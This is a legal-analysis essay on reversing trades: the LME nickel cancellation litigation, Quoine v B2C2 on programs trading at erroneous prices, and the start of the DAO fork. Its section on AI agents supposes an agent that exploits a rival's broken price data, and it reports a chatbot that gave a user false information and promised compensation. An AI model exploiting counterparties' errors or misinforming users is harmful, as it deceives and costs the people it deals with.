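Like other central counterparties, the LME's clearing house, LME Clear, collects margin in case a member fails to pay. Suppose a member had sold futures on 1,000 tonnes of nickel at the March 7 closing price. Buying them back at $80,000 a tonne would have cost $31.9 million more than the sale price, so LME Clear would have asked for roughly that much in extra collateral. The first demand of the day was due at 9 a.m., and members had one hour to meet any later ones.

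Many members held short positions because of their clients' bets. A bank that takes the other side of a client's private short position gains if the price rises and loses if it falls, so it may sell futures on the LME to offset that risk. When the price jumps, the bank owes cash to LME Clear within hours and has to get it from the client, who may not have it.

| Date and basis | Price per tonne used | Extra margin |
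|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Up to about $29,000 | $2.6 billion, then a record |
| March 7 | Up to about $55,000 | $7.05 billion |
| March 8, if the trades stood and LME Clear used the morning's price | About $80,000 | $19.75 billion |
| March 8, if the trades stood and LME Clear used the previous day's close | $48,078 | $570 million or $750 million |

These are the courts' figures, and the two courts differ on the last one. The FCA gives higher figures for the first two days.

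Members had struggled to meet the payment demands of March 7. Three missed the 9 a.m. deadline, two said they were out of cash, and one had still not paid at the end of the day. When a colleague circulated the figure of $19.75 billion at 7:24 the next morning, LME Clear expected at least five members to default. Chamberlain thought at least four more were at risk. He knew of only one default on the LME since 2010.

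If a member defaults, LME Clear takes over its positions and has to close them. Closing a short position means buying nickel, which raises the price and leads to larger margin calls on everyone else who is short. More members may then default. Adrian Farnham, who ran LME Clear, called this a "death spiral". Defaulting members would also have had to stop trading copper, aluminium and everything else on the exchange, which would have harmed clients in those markets who had no part in the nickel trades.

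The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Elliott Associates LP & Anor, R (on the application of)* (Males, 2024) points out a gap in this reasoning. Once the LME had suspended trading, LME Clear could not have bought any nickel, so the spiral could not have begun until the market reopened. But LME Clear would have lacked collateral in the meantime, contrary to its legal duties, and the same danger would have arisen when trading resumed.

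### The alternatives to cancelling

The simplest alternative was to let the trades stand and collect margin at the prices people had paid. Everyone who spoke at the 9 a.m. meeting rejected this, because they thought those prices were meaningless and because it would have meant demanding $19.75 billion in margin.

The LME could also have suspended the market and let the trades stand, with LME Clear calculating margin from the previous day's close until trading resumed. That would have cut the margin due by more than 95%. Some would still have been due, presumably because anyone who had bought at $80,000 would have had a large loss once LME Clear valued the purchase at $48,078. Farnham rejected this option. He argued that nobody knew what nickel was really worth that morning, so LME Clear might have held far too little collateral. He also thought that some members might fail to pay even the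 smaller sum.

The claimants' expert, a former head of market operations at the LME, replied that if the LME thought the morning's prices were meaningless, the last meaningful price was the previous day's close, and LME Clear could safely use it. This argument has some force, since the clearing house did use that price for the positions that remained after the cancellation. If nickel was really worth $80,000, those positions lacked collateral too. But keeping the new trades would have added to an exposure that LME Clear could not measure, and Swift and Bright thought Farnham was right to be cautious.

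The rulebook also allowed the LME to change the price of a trade, as futures exchanges in the US sometimes do. Those at the meeting rejected this as unfair, because people might never have traded at the adjusted prices. Swift and Bright added that the claimants had not said what the new prices should have been. Elliott, one of the firms that sued, dropped the point on appeal. Males suggests it did so because an adjustment would also have removed some or all of its profit.

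Finally, the LME could have cancelled only the later trades. In court, the claimants suggested starting from when the price was 20% above the previous close, or from 4:49 a.m., when the Hong Kong team switched off the price bands. Nobody at the meeting thought they could tell when the market had become disorderly, so Chamberlain went back to the last time he was sure it had been orderly, the close on March 7. This was simple but had odd results. At 1:22 a.m. the highest price so far was $50,225, only about 4.5% above the close. The LME cancelled trades at that price but upheld those from the day before, when nickel had risen 15 times as much.

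### The claims

Elliott, a US hedge fund, had concluded in 2021 that nickel would rise in price. It bought options that let it buy nickel at between $23,000 and $27,000 a tonne, whatever the market price. On the morning of March 8 it sold nickel at the new prices, and it said the cancellation had cost it $456 million in profits. Jane Street, a trading firm, said it had lost $15 million.

Both firms sued the LME and LME Clear. They accepted that the LME had been right to suspend trading and challenged only the cancellation. The LME is a commercial company, but it also regulates its market under UK law, so both sides agreed that the courts could review its decision much as they would a government body's. In such a case, judges can uphold a decision they would not have made themselves, provided that the decision-maker had the power to make it and followed a fair procedure, and that a reasonable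 body could have reached it.

Winning on those grounds alone would not have entitled the firms to compensation, because a UK statute protects an exchange from paying damages for its acts as a regulator unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights. Neither firm alleged bad faith, so their claims for compensation depended on the right to peaceful enjoyment of possessions under the European Convention on Human Rights.

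### The power to cancel

Under its Rule 22, the LME "may cancel, vary or correct any Agreed Trade or Contract" where it considers this appropriate. The rule was in force before March 8, so the LME had already reserved this power, unlike Quoine, a cryptocurrency platform that reversed trades without having done so. EU legislation that the UK had adopted also required exchanges to be able to cancel trades "in exceptional cases", and both courts interpreted Rule 22 as limited to such cases.

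The claimants argued that the LME's power to cancel trades was narrower. They cited another LME rule, which ties cancellation to published procedures, and a technical regulation on cancelling trades when a trading system or its volatility controls malfunction. They said no such malfunction had occurred. The High Court held that Rule 22 applied independently, and that the technical regulation dealt with the risks of algorithmic trading. The Court of Appeal also rejected the claimants' argument. According to City AM's *Elliott's appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024), it held that the law required the LME to have this power for extreme price movements over a short period, "which is precisely what occurred". Males treats such a movement as the typical case for the power, even if every trade is genuine.

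Neither the rulebook nor the legislation defines an orderly market. The claimants' expert thought a market was orderly as long as people could place orders, the system matched and published them properly, and nobody was cheating. By that definition, the nickel market was orderly. A short squeeze explained the price, as Chamberlain would have discovered if he had looked into it. Instead, he had compared the futures price with the value of physical nickel and found no news that could explain the gap. The judges accepted his approach because it was consistent with guidance from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, which mentions large concentrated positions as a possible cause of disorder. The squeeze therefore helped the LME's case, because it raised the price for a reason unrelated to the metal's value.

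Chamberlain's test amounts to recognising disorder when he sees it, which lawyers call the elephant test. Swift and Bright admitted that judges should do better than that, but considered the head of an exchange "more akin to a zoologist than a judge". That comparison is generous, because Chamberlain reached his conclusion within 20 minutes of waking up. The High Court also doubted that he could have learned anything reliable about the squeeze in time. But the FCA later published emails from the previous evening in which two LME managers had already attributed most of the rise to short traders buying to close their positions.

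The rule gave traders less warning than the US thresholds do. Traders could know that the LME might cancel trades in an emergency, but they could not predict the price that would trigger this, the time from which trades would be cancelled, or which trades would be affected. The High Court found the rule precise enough for "highly sophisticated and well-resourced commercial actors" who had chosen to trade under it. That finding would be harder to justify for a small investor.

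### Consent through the rulebook

Neither Elliott nor Jane Street was a member of the LME. They traded through members, which had to make their clients accept the LME's rules. The High Court thought this "highly significant". It reasoned that the firms had lawyers and experience and could have traded nickel privately or not at all, so they became subject to Rule 22 through "their deliberate free choice and consent".

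Swift and Bright compared the case with that of Mr Sims, a council tenant who lost his home under a term of his own tenancy agreement. The Supreme Court had described his loss as the result of a bargain he had made himself. Swift and Bright doubted that Mr Sims had read the agreement carefully, but said that his consent had still more or less decided his case, so a hedge fund's consent was certainly enough in this one.

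On its own, this argument would support almost any reserved power, because every user of an exchange has accepted its rules. Firms also had limited choice about accepting the LME's rules, because they could not easily avoid its market. The LME describes its prices as a global reference, and private nickel deals often use them.

The Court of Appeal gave consent a smaller role. *The English Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of LME nickel crisis claims*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that a public body has to use a power lawfully, fairly and rationally, even if people willingly accepted that power. Consent still affected what the traders owned, but it did not lower the standard for the LME's conduct. This seems the better view, because a trader who accepts that an exchange may cancel trades in an emergency has not agreed to careless or biased cancellations.

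### Consultation and conflicts of interest

English law generally requires a public body to hear from people before using a statutory power that would seriously harm them, unless doing so would be impossible, impractical or pointless. The LME did not ask Elliott or Jane Street for their views, but it did hear from members worried about their margin calls, who began contacting Chamberlain at about 6 a.m. The claimants called this a one-sided consultation.

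The High Court held that the LME had wide discretion over whether and whom to consult. It reasoned that the matter was urgent, that the LME had no direct relationship with the two firms, and that they would only have told Chamberlain what he already knew, that cancellation would cost them money. The Court of Appeal corrected part of this, holding, according to Freshfields, that judges can decide for themselves what fairness requires and need not leave it to the exchange. But the appeal judges also thought there was no time for more consultation than the suspension notice had allowed. That notice, issued at 8:15, said the LME might reverse or adjust the morning's trades, and Elliott knew of it within minutes.

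Elliott could have written to the LME between 8:15 and noon, but the notice did not ask for comments, and the crucial meeting was over before 10 a.m. Elliott might also have proposed something the meeting had not considered, such as cancelling only the trades made after 4:49. The judges were probably right that hearing from Elliott would not have changed the outcome, but people who lose hundreds of millions of dollars may still want to have been heard.

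The claimants came close to arguing conflict of interest as a separate ground, but did not do so. The LME and LME Clear are profit-making companies with the same owner, Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing, and LME Clear stood to lose if members defaulted. The claimants argued that it was not the LME's role to protect some traders from bad decisions at the expense of others. The High Court replied that Chamberlain was concerned that members would default, which could have damaged the whole market, and not merely that they would lose money. It saw no unfairness in the early calls, because the callers had told him nothing new.

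This does not fully remove the worry, since pressure can influence a decision without adding information. The FCA found that at 6:30 a.m. one member had written to an LME board member, "now you have to cancel trades and reset to the London close". The LME did both. Its managers may well have reached the same decision independently, since the margin figures gave them reason enough, but without notes of the meeting outsiders cannot easily check.

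### Property rights

Jane Street traded on the LME's electronic system, which quickly turned its trades into full contracts. Elliott traded with members by telephone or message, and the clearing house had not finished matching its trades when the LME cancelled them. Under the rulebook, a trade at that stage only obliges both sides to submit it for clearing. The High Court therefore found that Jane Street had possessions that the Convention protects and Elliott did not.

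The Court of Appeal disagreed about Elliott. It reasoned that everyone was already committed to the trades, which would have cleared without the cancellation, and that a right to protection should not depend on how many administrative steps remain. Elliott still lost, because its rights had always been subject to the LME's lawful power to cancel. The law firm Linklaters' commentary, *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*, calls this a "built-in qualification". The court also held that any interference with the trades was justified and proportionate.

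A reserved power can therefore define what a trader owns, as well as authorise a reversal. If it does, a lawful cancellation takes nothing from the trader. This argument depends on the court's other finding, because otherwise an exchange could weaken everyone's property rights by writing broader powers into its rules.

Jane Street did not appeal. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal on October 7, 2024, and the Supreme Court refused permission for another on January 29, 2025. According to *Judicial review*, a page on the LME's website, three other groups of investors, including the investment firms AQR and Winton, then dropped similar claims. No trader won compensation from the courts.

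### The price bands and the fine

The High Court heard that the LME's price bands, unlike those on US stock exchanges, did not stop a trade that both sides wanted. Members could call the LME, confirm that the trade was genuine and have it accepted. The judges found that switching off the bands had made no real difference to the price, relying largely on a witness statement from the LME's chief operating officer. They acknowledged that Oliver Wyman's review had taken a different view.

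The FCA reached the opposite conclusion in March 2025, two months after the litigation ended. The LME had two sets of bands. One limited the gap between consecutive trades, mainly to catch typing errors and runaway programs. The other was wider and limited how far the price could move in an hour, to $6,000 on March 8. After the Hong Kong team switched off both, the price rose by more than $41,000 in 79 minutes. At one point it jumped $5,300 between two trades eight seconds apart.

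The staff in Hong Kong suspended the nickel price bands as they had learned to do, and colleagues in London had told them the day before that this would be fine. Nobody had trained them to treat extreme prices as a sign of disorder, or told them that senior managers were worried. They emailed warnings to addresses that nobody monitored overnight. Chamberlain and his colleagues decided to cancel the trades without knowing that the bands were off, and found out only around the following day. The LME did not tell the FCA about the suspension until May 19, although the regulator did not accuse it of deliberate deception.

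The FCA fined the LME £9,245,900, after a 30% discount for settling early. The fine was the FCA's first enforcement action against a UK exchange, and it was not for cancelling the trades. In its response, reprinted in Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange*, the LME accepted that the price had risen faster than it would have if certain systems had worked differently.

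The bands would probably not have prevented the crisis. The FCA itself considers private short positions the largest cause of the price swings. If the hourly band had stayed at $6,000, nickel could still have reached roughly $73,000 by 7 a.m. A simple proportional estimate puts the resulting margin demand at about $15 billion instead of $19.75 billion, which would probably still have been too much for several members. A telephone call to London at 4:49 might have helped more. If the market had been suspended at $60,000, the demand would have been about $7.4 billion by the same estimate, close to what members had just managed to pay.

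The LME has since changed the rules that let the price rise so far. When nickel trading resumed on March 16, 2022, the exchange imposed a daily limit of 15% in either direction. Applied to the March 7 close, that limit would have stopped the price at about $55,300. Overnight nickel trading resumed only a year later. Members now report large private positions to the LME every week, which gives the exchange a better chance of anticipating another squeeze. In 2025 the FCA issued new rules on the risks that private positions pose to exchanges.

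### Who should have borne the loss?

Critics argued that the LME had rescued traders who had bet badly at the expense of those who had bet well. City AM's *London Metal Exchange looks to 'strengthen' its position after winning nickel case* describes Tsingshan as facing a multibillion-dollar loss before the exchange intervened. *Everyone loses as London's High Court rules for LME in nickel case* (Godell, 2023) focuses its account of the crisis on one trader's "colossal short position". Jane Street said that people should be able to rely on trades made in good faith, according to *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (Tobin and Desai, 2023).

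Oliver Wyman found that many traders were short, which makes it harder to blame the squeeze on one of them. The cancellation also only partly rescued short traders. One who had bought nickel at $80,000 a tonne that morning got the money back, but also got back the short position and all its losses up to the March 7 close. Elliott kept the gains it had made by that close, when its options were worth at least $21,000 a tonne. It mainly lost the gains that the squeeze had added overnight, which had little to do with its original judgement about nickel.

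The LME shifted a large loss from one group of traders to another because the first group's failure would have hurt others. Knight Capital got little such help after its software failed in 2012, and its near-collapse did not threaten the New York Stock Exchange. If exchanges can reverse trades because of systemic risk, a trader whose losses endanger the whole market is better protected than one whose losses endanger only itself. Large short traders then have less reason to limit their bets, and brokers have less reason to ask how much a client owes elsewhere.

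The case for the LME is that letting the trades stand would probably have been worse for people who had taken no part in the squeeze. A broker's default would have harmed its clients in every metal. Elliott might not have received its $456 million either, because the money would have had to come through a clearing house just after five or more of its members had failed. Somebody had to decide that morning, and it would have been hard to write a rule in advance that covered a price doubling in five hours. If judges had been willing to replace the exchange's view with their own a year later, managers in the next crisis might have waited for legal advice while the losses grew. Freshfields quotes the Court of Appeal's conclusion that the LME had "effectively no choice".

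That may be true of 9 a.m. on March 8, but it was less true of the evening before. The LME's managers knew then that a further rise could cause defaults, and they told the FCA that they might have to suspend trading. They still opened the market overnight and left it to junior staff they had not briefed. The courts gave the LME wide discretion because the situation was urgent, but the LME had caused some of that urgency itself.

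The strongest complaint is therefore about compensation. The fine went to the regulator and was less than 3% of Elliott's claimed loss, which The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange* converts to £360 million. The LME's rules already allow compensation when a committee takes certain other emergency measures, such as deferring settlement. Rule 22 has no such provision, so the traders who happened to sell nickel that morning bore the cost of protecting the entire market.

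## Quoine v B2C2: reversing trades made by two programs

The LME could cancel its nickel trades because its rulebook gave it that power. But Quoine, a Singapore company that ran a cryptocurrency exchange, had told its users that filled orders were irreversible. In April 2017 it reversed 13 trades anyway, after a fault of its own had let one trader sell ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for about 250 times the market price. No human on either side knew of the trades until they were over, so the courts had to decide how the law of mistake applies to contracts made by programs.

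### How the price rose 250-fold

Quoine also did about 98% of the market making on its own exchange. Its "Quoter Program" read prices on other exchanges and placed buy and sell orders near those prices. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed the passwords of several important systems but forgot to update the Quoter Program, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The program lost its price data and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine's staff got no warning because the alerts for such errors were off.

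Over the next six days, traders used up most of the existing orders. Two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine and had to keep enough assets in their accounts to repay it. Quoine's software estimated the cost of repayment from the available orders. On April 19, with hardly any ordinary offers left, it calculated that both customers might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best available price.

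B2C2, a trading firm, also sold through a program, which normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on Quoine's exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, knew that the program would fail if there were too few orders, so he gave it a backup price of 10 bitcoins per ether, having first tried a far higher number and then 50. The market price was about 0.04, so nobody would normally have accepted an offer at 10, but on the night of April 19 it became the cheapest one left.

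Suppose the software needed 10 ether for Pulsar. They would cost 0.4 bitcoins at the market price but 100 at B2C2's. The exchange would settle the trade at once, taking 100 bitcoins from Pulsar's account and adding them to B2C2's, without checking whether Pulsar had that many. Pulsar had about 13.5 bitcoins, but the software sold some 3,000 on its behalf. At the market price, 13.5 bitcoins would have bought more ether than 3,000 did at B2C2's price. Over all 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092.5 bitcoins for ether worth about 12.4.

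At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine's chief technical officer, strongly encouraged by Pulsar, decided that day to cancel the trades and reverse the entries in the accounts. Before the reversal, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoins across nine exchanges. Like the hedging firms on US stock exchanges, B2C2 risked losing one side of a position while keeping the other.

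Quoine had a large stake in its decision to reverse the trades. If they stood, it would owe B2C2 the bitcoins. It would then have to recover them from two customers who did not have them and could blame Quoine for the loss.

### Why "irreversible" bound the exchange

B2C2 sued, and in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) Judge Simon Thorley of the Singapore International Commercial Court held that Quoine had broken its contract. The Court of Appeal agreed by four to one in February 2020. The judges disagreed about the doctrine of mistake, but all five found that Quoine's terms gave it no power to cancel the trades.

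Under the terms, "once an order is filled", the platform would notify users and "such an action is irreversible". Quoine argued that this bound its users but not Quoine. The judges found no such exception in the clause. The sentences on either side of it limited Quoine's liability, so this part of the agreement clearly dealt with Quoine's position too.

Quoine also wanted the court to read an unwritten term into the agreement that would let the company reverse trades made at abnormal prices after a technical failure. Singapore's courts add such a term only where the parties have left a gap, and this agreement already covered what happened to filled orders.

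Quoine's better argument relied on a page about risks posted on its website four weeks before the trades. The page warned that Quoine might cancel a transaction made at an "aberrant value", which looks like reserving the right to do so. But the page read like a summary of risks, and Quoine had not told users that it changed their agreement. One clause purported to let Quoine change its terms without notice, but the judges held that users still needed a reasonable way to learn of a change so that they could decide whether to stay. The majority added that the warning covered only cases where a system failure made the price differ from what the user intended, because otherwise Quoine could cancel any trade it considered unreasonable.

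This part of the ruling is persuasive, because Quoine announced one rule and applied another, which is one of the failures on Fuller's list. But the protection is fairly thin. The court enforced finality because Quoine had promised it, and Quoine could have avoided the problem with a clearer clause and an email to its users.

### Mistake when nobody is watching

Quoine's remaining argument was that the trades had never been binding contracts. Singapore law recognises two kinds of unilateral mistake, where only one side is mistaken. If one party is wrong about a basic term such as the price, and the other actually knows this, there is no contract. If the other party ought to have known but didn't, and also behaved unconscionably, a court may set the contract aside under equity. Equity is a more flexible body of rules that lets judges protect third parties.

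A mistake about background facts is not enough, at least for the first kind. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats, thinking they were old. The seller could enforce the sale even if he knew the trainer was wrong about the oats' age, but not if he knew the trainer believed the contract promised old oats.

These rules depend on what somebody knew. If Ben sees Ana's $40 share on sale for $4 and realises that she has misplaced a decimal point, he cannot hold her to the price. If Ben's program buys the share while he is asleep, nobody realises at the time of the sale that the price is a mistake. The academics Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik warned that traders could then escape the law of mistake by using programs.

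Quoine asked the court to imagine that the traders had met on an exchange floor that night and to consider what they would have known. The majority rejected this as artificial because the traders had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had not reserved a right to review the results.

Instead, the majority looked at the programmer's knowledge. Both programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so B2C2's prices could be traced to Boonen's decisions. The court asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his backup price, and whether he meant to profit from that. He did not have to foresee the exact mistake, only the type. His knowledge was relevant up to the time the contract was made, so it would have counted if he had discovered Quoine's fault on April 18 and left his program running to exploit it.

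On the evidence, Boonen had not known this. Thorley accepted that the backup price was mainly meant to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual market conditions. Boonen thought such a trade unlikely and had never considered that Quoine's software might force borrowers to buy. He had changed his code on April 13, the day of Quoine's error, but this was a coincidence. The majority gave little weight to his email because he sent it after the trades, and its alarmed tone suggested that he had not been waiting for them.

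The majority also found that Pulsar's mistake was not about a term of the contract. Both programs had traded at exactly the prices their instructions produced. Pulsar had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, an error more like the trainer's belief about the oats. On this reasoning, a contract between two programs that run as written will rarely be void for mistake, however absurd the price.

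### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. He considered the answer obvious, and Boonen had already given it in his email. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that using them did not mean accepting every result of an obvious breakdown.

He thought the majority's test required unrealistic foresight, because Quoine could win only by showing that Boonen had known, long before the trades, that every possible trade at 10 bitcoins would result from an error. A human trader's knowledge depends heavily on market conditions at the time, but the majority's test excluded those conditions unless somebody happened to be watching.

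Mance agreed that the mistake did not fit the stricter rule, so he relied on equity. Under equity, a court could refuse to undo a trade if an innocent third party had since bought the bitcoins, but nobody had argued that B2C2's resales should prevent a reversal. Mance also did not think that Quoine's carelessness settled the matter, since the same question would arise if a mouse had caused the fault by eating through a cable.

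Like the US rules on clearly erroneous trades, his test depends on how obvious the error was. But the US rules set thresholds in advance, whereas his test would leave the decision to a judge years later. That decision is easy when a price is 250 times the usual level but much harder when it is only twice that level, since a squeeze like the one in nickel can double a price without any programming error.

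A worse problem with the majority's test is that it favours programmers who do not think about the consequences of their code. Boonen won partly because he had not considered in any detail when his backup price might apply. Asking what he *should* have known was meant to limit this advantage, but it did little here, even though he had chosen a price 250 times the market rate.

Mance's answer on mistake is therefore more convincing, but it does not fully justify what Quoine did. Pulsar could have asked a court to set the trades aside. Instead, Quoine, which had caused the problem and had promised not to reverse trades, decided the matter within a day. Mance thought Quoine could act for the two borrowers because it had made the purchases on their behalf. The majority merely assumed that Quoine could rely on a mistake in other people's contracts, because the parties had not disputed the point.

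### Damages instead of bitcoins

B2C2 wanted the court to order Quoine to put the bitcoins back. Thorley refused because the price of bitcoin had risen so much by 2019 that the order would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. B2C2 was left with a claim for damages, which the court would assess separately.

Thorley had also found that Quoine held the bitcoins on trust, so they belonged to B2C2 even while Quoine kept them. The Court of Appeal disagreed, without deciding whether bitcoin can be held on trust. Quoine did not keep a matching set of coins for each customer, and bought more when it ran short. It had also warned customers that they might lose their assets if it went bankrupt. The judges compared the arrangement to a bank account, in which the bank owes its customer money but does not hold particular banknotes for them.

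The reversal was therefore a breach of contract, but the court did not undo it. Pulsar and Tomita kept the benefit of the cancellation, while Quoine became liable to B2C2. This at least put the loss on the company whose fault had led to the trades. The case also shows how delay can make a reversal hard to correct, because the same number of bitcoins was worth far more two years later.

### Programs that learn or plan

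The majority could look to Boonen's knowledge because his program did only what he had told it to do. An AI agent may take actions that nobody planned. Thorley expected the law to develop for such cases, especially where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Agentic commerce*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, also stresses that the courts treated the programs as "mere machines" because they were deterministic. The table applies each test to some harder cases, assuming that no third party has yet relied on the trade.

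| What happened | Majority's test | Lord Mance's test |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer sets an absurd price to trap faulty programs | A court could probably set the trade aside | A court could set it aside |
| A programmer sets an absurd backup price with no such plan, like Boonen | The trade stands | A court could set it aside |
| An AI agent infers that a rival's price data has failed and sets an absurd price to exploit this | The trade probably stands | A court could set it aside |
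| The same, but an employee reads the agent's plan beforehand and lets it continue | A court could probably set the trade aside | A court could set it aside |
| An AI agent agrees to an odd price for something with no market price | The trade stands | The trade probably stands |

The third case is the most troubling for the majority. Suppose B2C2 had told an AI agent to trade profitably, and the agent's log recorded that only a broken program would pay 10 bitcoins for an ether. A human trader who had that thought could not have enforced the contract, but B2C2 could have if the court considered only what its programmers had thought and none of them had thought this.

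A court might avoid this by treating the agent's recorded reasoning as B2C2's own knowledge, much as it would treat an employee's. Or it might find that B2C2 should have known, for instance because the agent had exploited faulty prices in tests. Either approach would extend the 2020 ruling, and the first would also give firms a reason to keep fewer logs.

Mance's test works better for agents because it depends on the trade itself, not on what a programmer foresaw. It still requires something to compare the price with. An agent that sells cheaply may have made an error or may be trying to raise cash before a deadline, and an outsider often cannot tell which. Agents can also resell what they buy within seconds, and because equity protects innocent buyers, it may be too late to reverse the trade by the time a human sees it.

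### The US rule on errors

Legislators have tried to solve parts of this problem. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that most US states have adopted, confirms that two programs can make a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. Section 10 deals with errors, mainly those made by people using someone else's program.

Suppose a customer means to order 100 light bulbs from a supplier's automated system but types 1,000. Under the Arizona State Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, the customer can escape the order if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The customer must also promptly report the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the goods or follow the supplier's instructions to destroy them, and must not have used or benefited from them. The parties cannot agree to remove this right, so it would apply even if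 the supplier called every order "irreversible", but not if a confirmation screen gave the customer a chance to correct the order.

The drafters thought that a customer could not adequately return something whose value had changed since delivery. Someone who accidentally bought ether might therefore lose the right to return it as soon as its price moved. This protects the seller from a customer who waits to see whether the mistake proves profitable, but it makes the rule nearly useless in markets where prices change quickly.

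Section 10 is narrower than some commentary on AI agents suggests, because it requires a human error made while dealing with *another person's* program. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses it as a possible way for users to reverse an agent's transactions, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes the right as applying even when the user made the error. But if a shopper asks their own agent for one printer cartridge and it orders 100, the shopper has not made the kind of error section 10 requires. The ordinary law of mistake applies instead, as it would have applied to Quoine's trades, although disputing the card payment may be quicker.

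Another part of section 10 may be more useful to businesses. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, the party that followed it can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. This rule covers machine errors as well as human ones. Two firms could agree, for example, that their agents must ask for confirmation of any price more than double the previous one.

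### The UN model law

In July 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact in whole or in part. It covers both deterministic programs and AI systems, according to UNCITRAL's guide (2025). A program's action is attributed to whoever the parties agreed on, or otherwise to the person who used the program to take such actions. That person cannot disown the action merely because it was unexpected.

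Article 8, which is optional, softens this. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if the person behind the program could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. The parties can agree otherwise, and the article leaves in place any platform rules for reversing erroneous trades.

The printer cartridge case shows how this differs from the US rule. The shopper could not reasonably have expected an order for 100, so the first condition is probably met. If the shop knew that the shopper had a single home printer and always bought one cartridge, it should have noticed the problem and could not enforce the order. A wholesaler that sold cartridges by the hundred probably could enforce it.

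It is less clear whether Article 8 would have helped Quoine. Pulsar could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, but B2C2 might have argued that the exchange's promise of irreversible trades counted as an agreement to the contrary. A court would also have had to decide whose knowledge mattered, and when. A reasonable trader watching the screen would have seen the error, but nobody at B2C2 was watching. Article 8 depends on what a party should have known, but it doesn't specify whether to imagine a human watching the trade. Mance and the majority disagreed on roughly that point.

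The drafters considered a separate rule on states of mind. One suggestion was to infer a person's knowledge or intention from the system's design and the circumstances of its use. They left the rule out because national laws and possible cases varied so much, and because judges could identify the relevant factors themselves. Article 8 also has no rule on third parties or on returning what has already changed hands, so a court would need other law for both.

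The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another template, meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this model law.

### Recent court decisions on AI agents

On August 4, 2026, a US federal appeals court lifted an order that had kept Comet, an agent from the AI company Perplexity that shops for users, off Amazon's site, according to Forkast's *The 9th Circuit's browser analogy leaves a liability vacuum*. The judges in the dispute between the two companies called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and compared it to a web browser. By that reasoning, the user is responsible for what the agent does, much as under the UN model law.

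But the case concerned laws against unauthorised computer access, not whether a purchase by an agent is binding. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that the ruling left room for retailers to enforce their terms of service and bring other contract and tort claims. A court could accept that Comet is a tool and still have to decide whether its user is bound by a mistaken order.

A Chinese court dealt more directly with a machine's promise. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* describes a chatbot that gave a user false information about admissions and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. The user sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost at first instance. The court held that AI cannot make a legally recognised expression of intent, so the promise was not a binding offer from the developer.

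Taken literally, that reasoning would undermine much automated trade, since no program has intentions. The result is easier to defend on the narrower grounds that the developer had not set up the chatbot to offer compensation and had warned users about errors. A shop that uses an agent to sell its goods is in a different position, because the agent's purpose is to make offers.

Mondaq's *Contracting by agent* argues that courts can ask whether the user's earlier instructions, together with what the agent later did, amount to consent, without deciding whether a machine can intend anything. Suppose a user authorises an agent to spend up to $50 and it agrees to pay $80. If the shop could see the limit, it has little reason to complain when the user refuses to pay. Its case for keeping the sale is much stronger if the limit appeared only in the user's private instructions, because it could not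 have known that anything was wrong.

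## Ethereum's 2016 fork after the DAO attack

Quoine could reverse trades by itself because it kept the accounts, but nobody had that kind of control over Ethereum. When an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO in June 2016, returning it required people all over the world to change the software they ran. Most did so within five weeks. A minority refused, so there are now two versions of Ethereum, one in which the investors got their ether back and one in which the attacker kept it.

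### The DAO and its flaw

The DAO ("decentralized autonomous organization") was a venture capital fund that ran as a smart contract, written by a start-up called Slock.it. Investors bought tokens with ether, at first 100 tokens for 1 ether, and the tokens let them vote on which projects to fund. By the end of the sale in May 2016, the fund held about $150 million, or 14% of all ether, according to Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, a history by supporters of the chain that rejected the fork. The history is openly partisan, but the other side accepts many of the details it cites.

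Investors who wanted to leave could "split" from the fund, which moved their share into a new fund with the same code, known as a child DAO. The code sent out the ether before it updated its record of what it owed, so a program that asked again in between could collect twice. On June 17 an attacker's program did this repeatedly and moved about $53 million of ether into a child DAO. The DAO's makers already knew of this type of flaw in similar software, according to WithSecure Labs (2016), but one of them had assured investors that the fund was not at risk.

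The attacker could not spend the ether immediately, because a child DAO had to complete a start-up period before paying anything out. On the day of the attack, Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin (2016), put the delay at about 27 days in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*. Cryptonewz (2016) later gave July 27 as the date the ether would become available. Ethereum's users therefore had more than a month to decide what to do, compared with the single morning the London Metal Exchange (LME) had to decide about its nickel trades.

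### Doing nothing, freezing or forking

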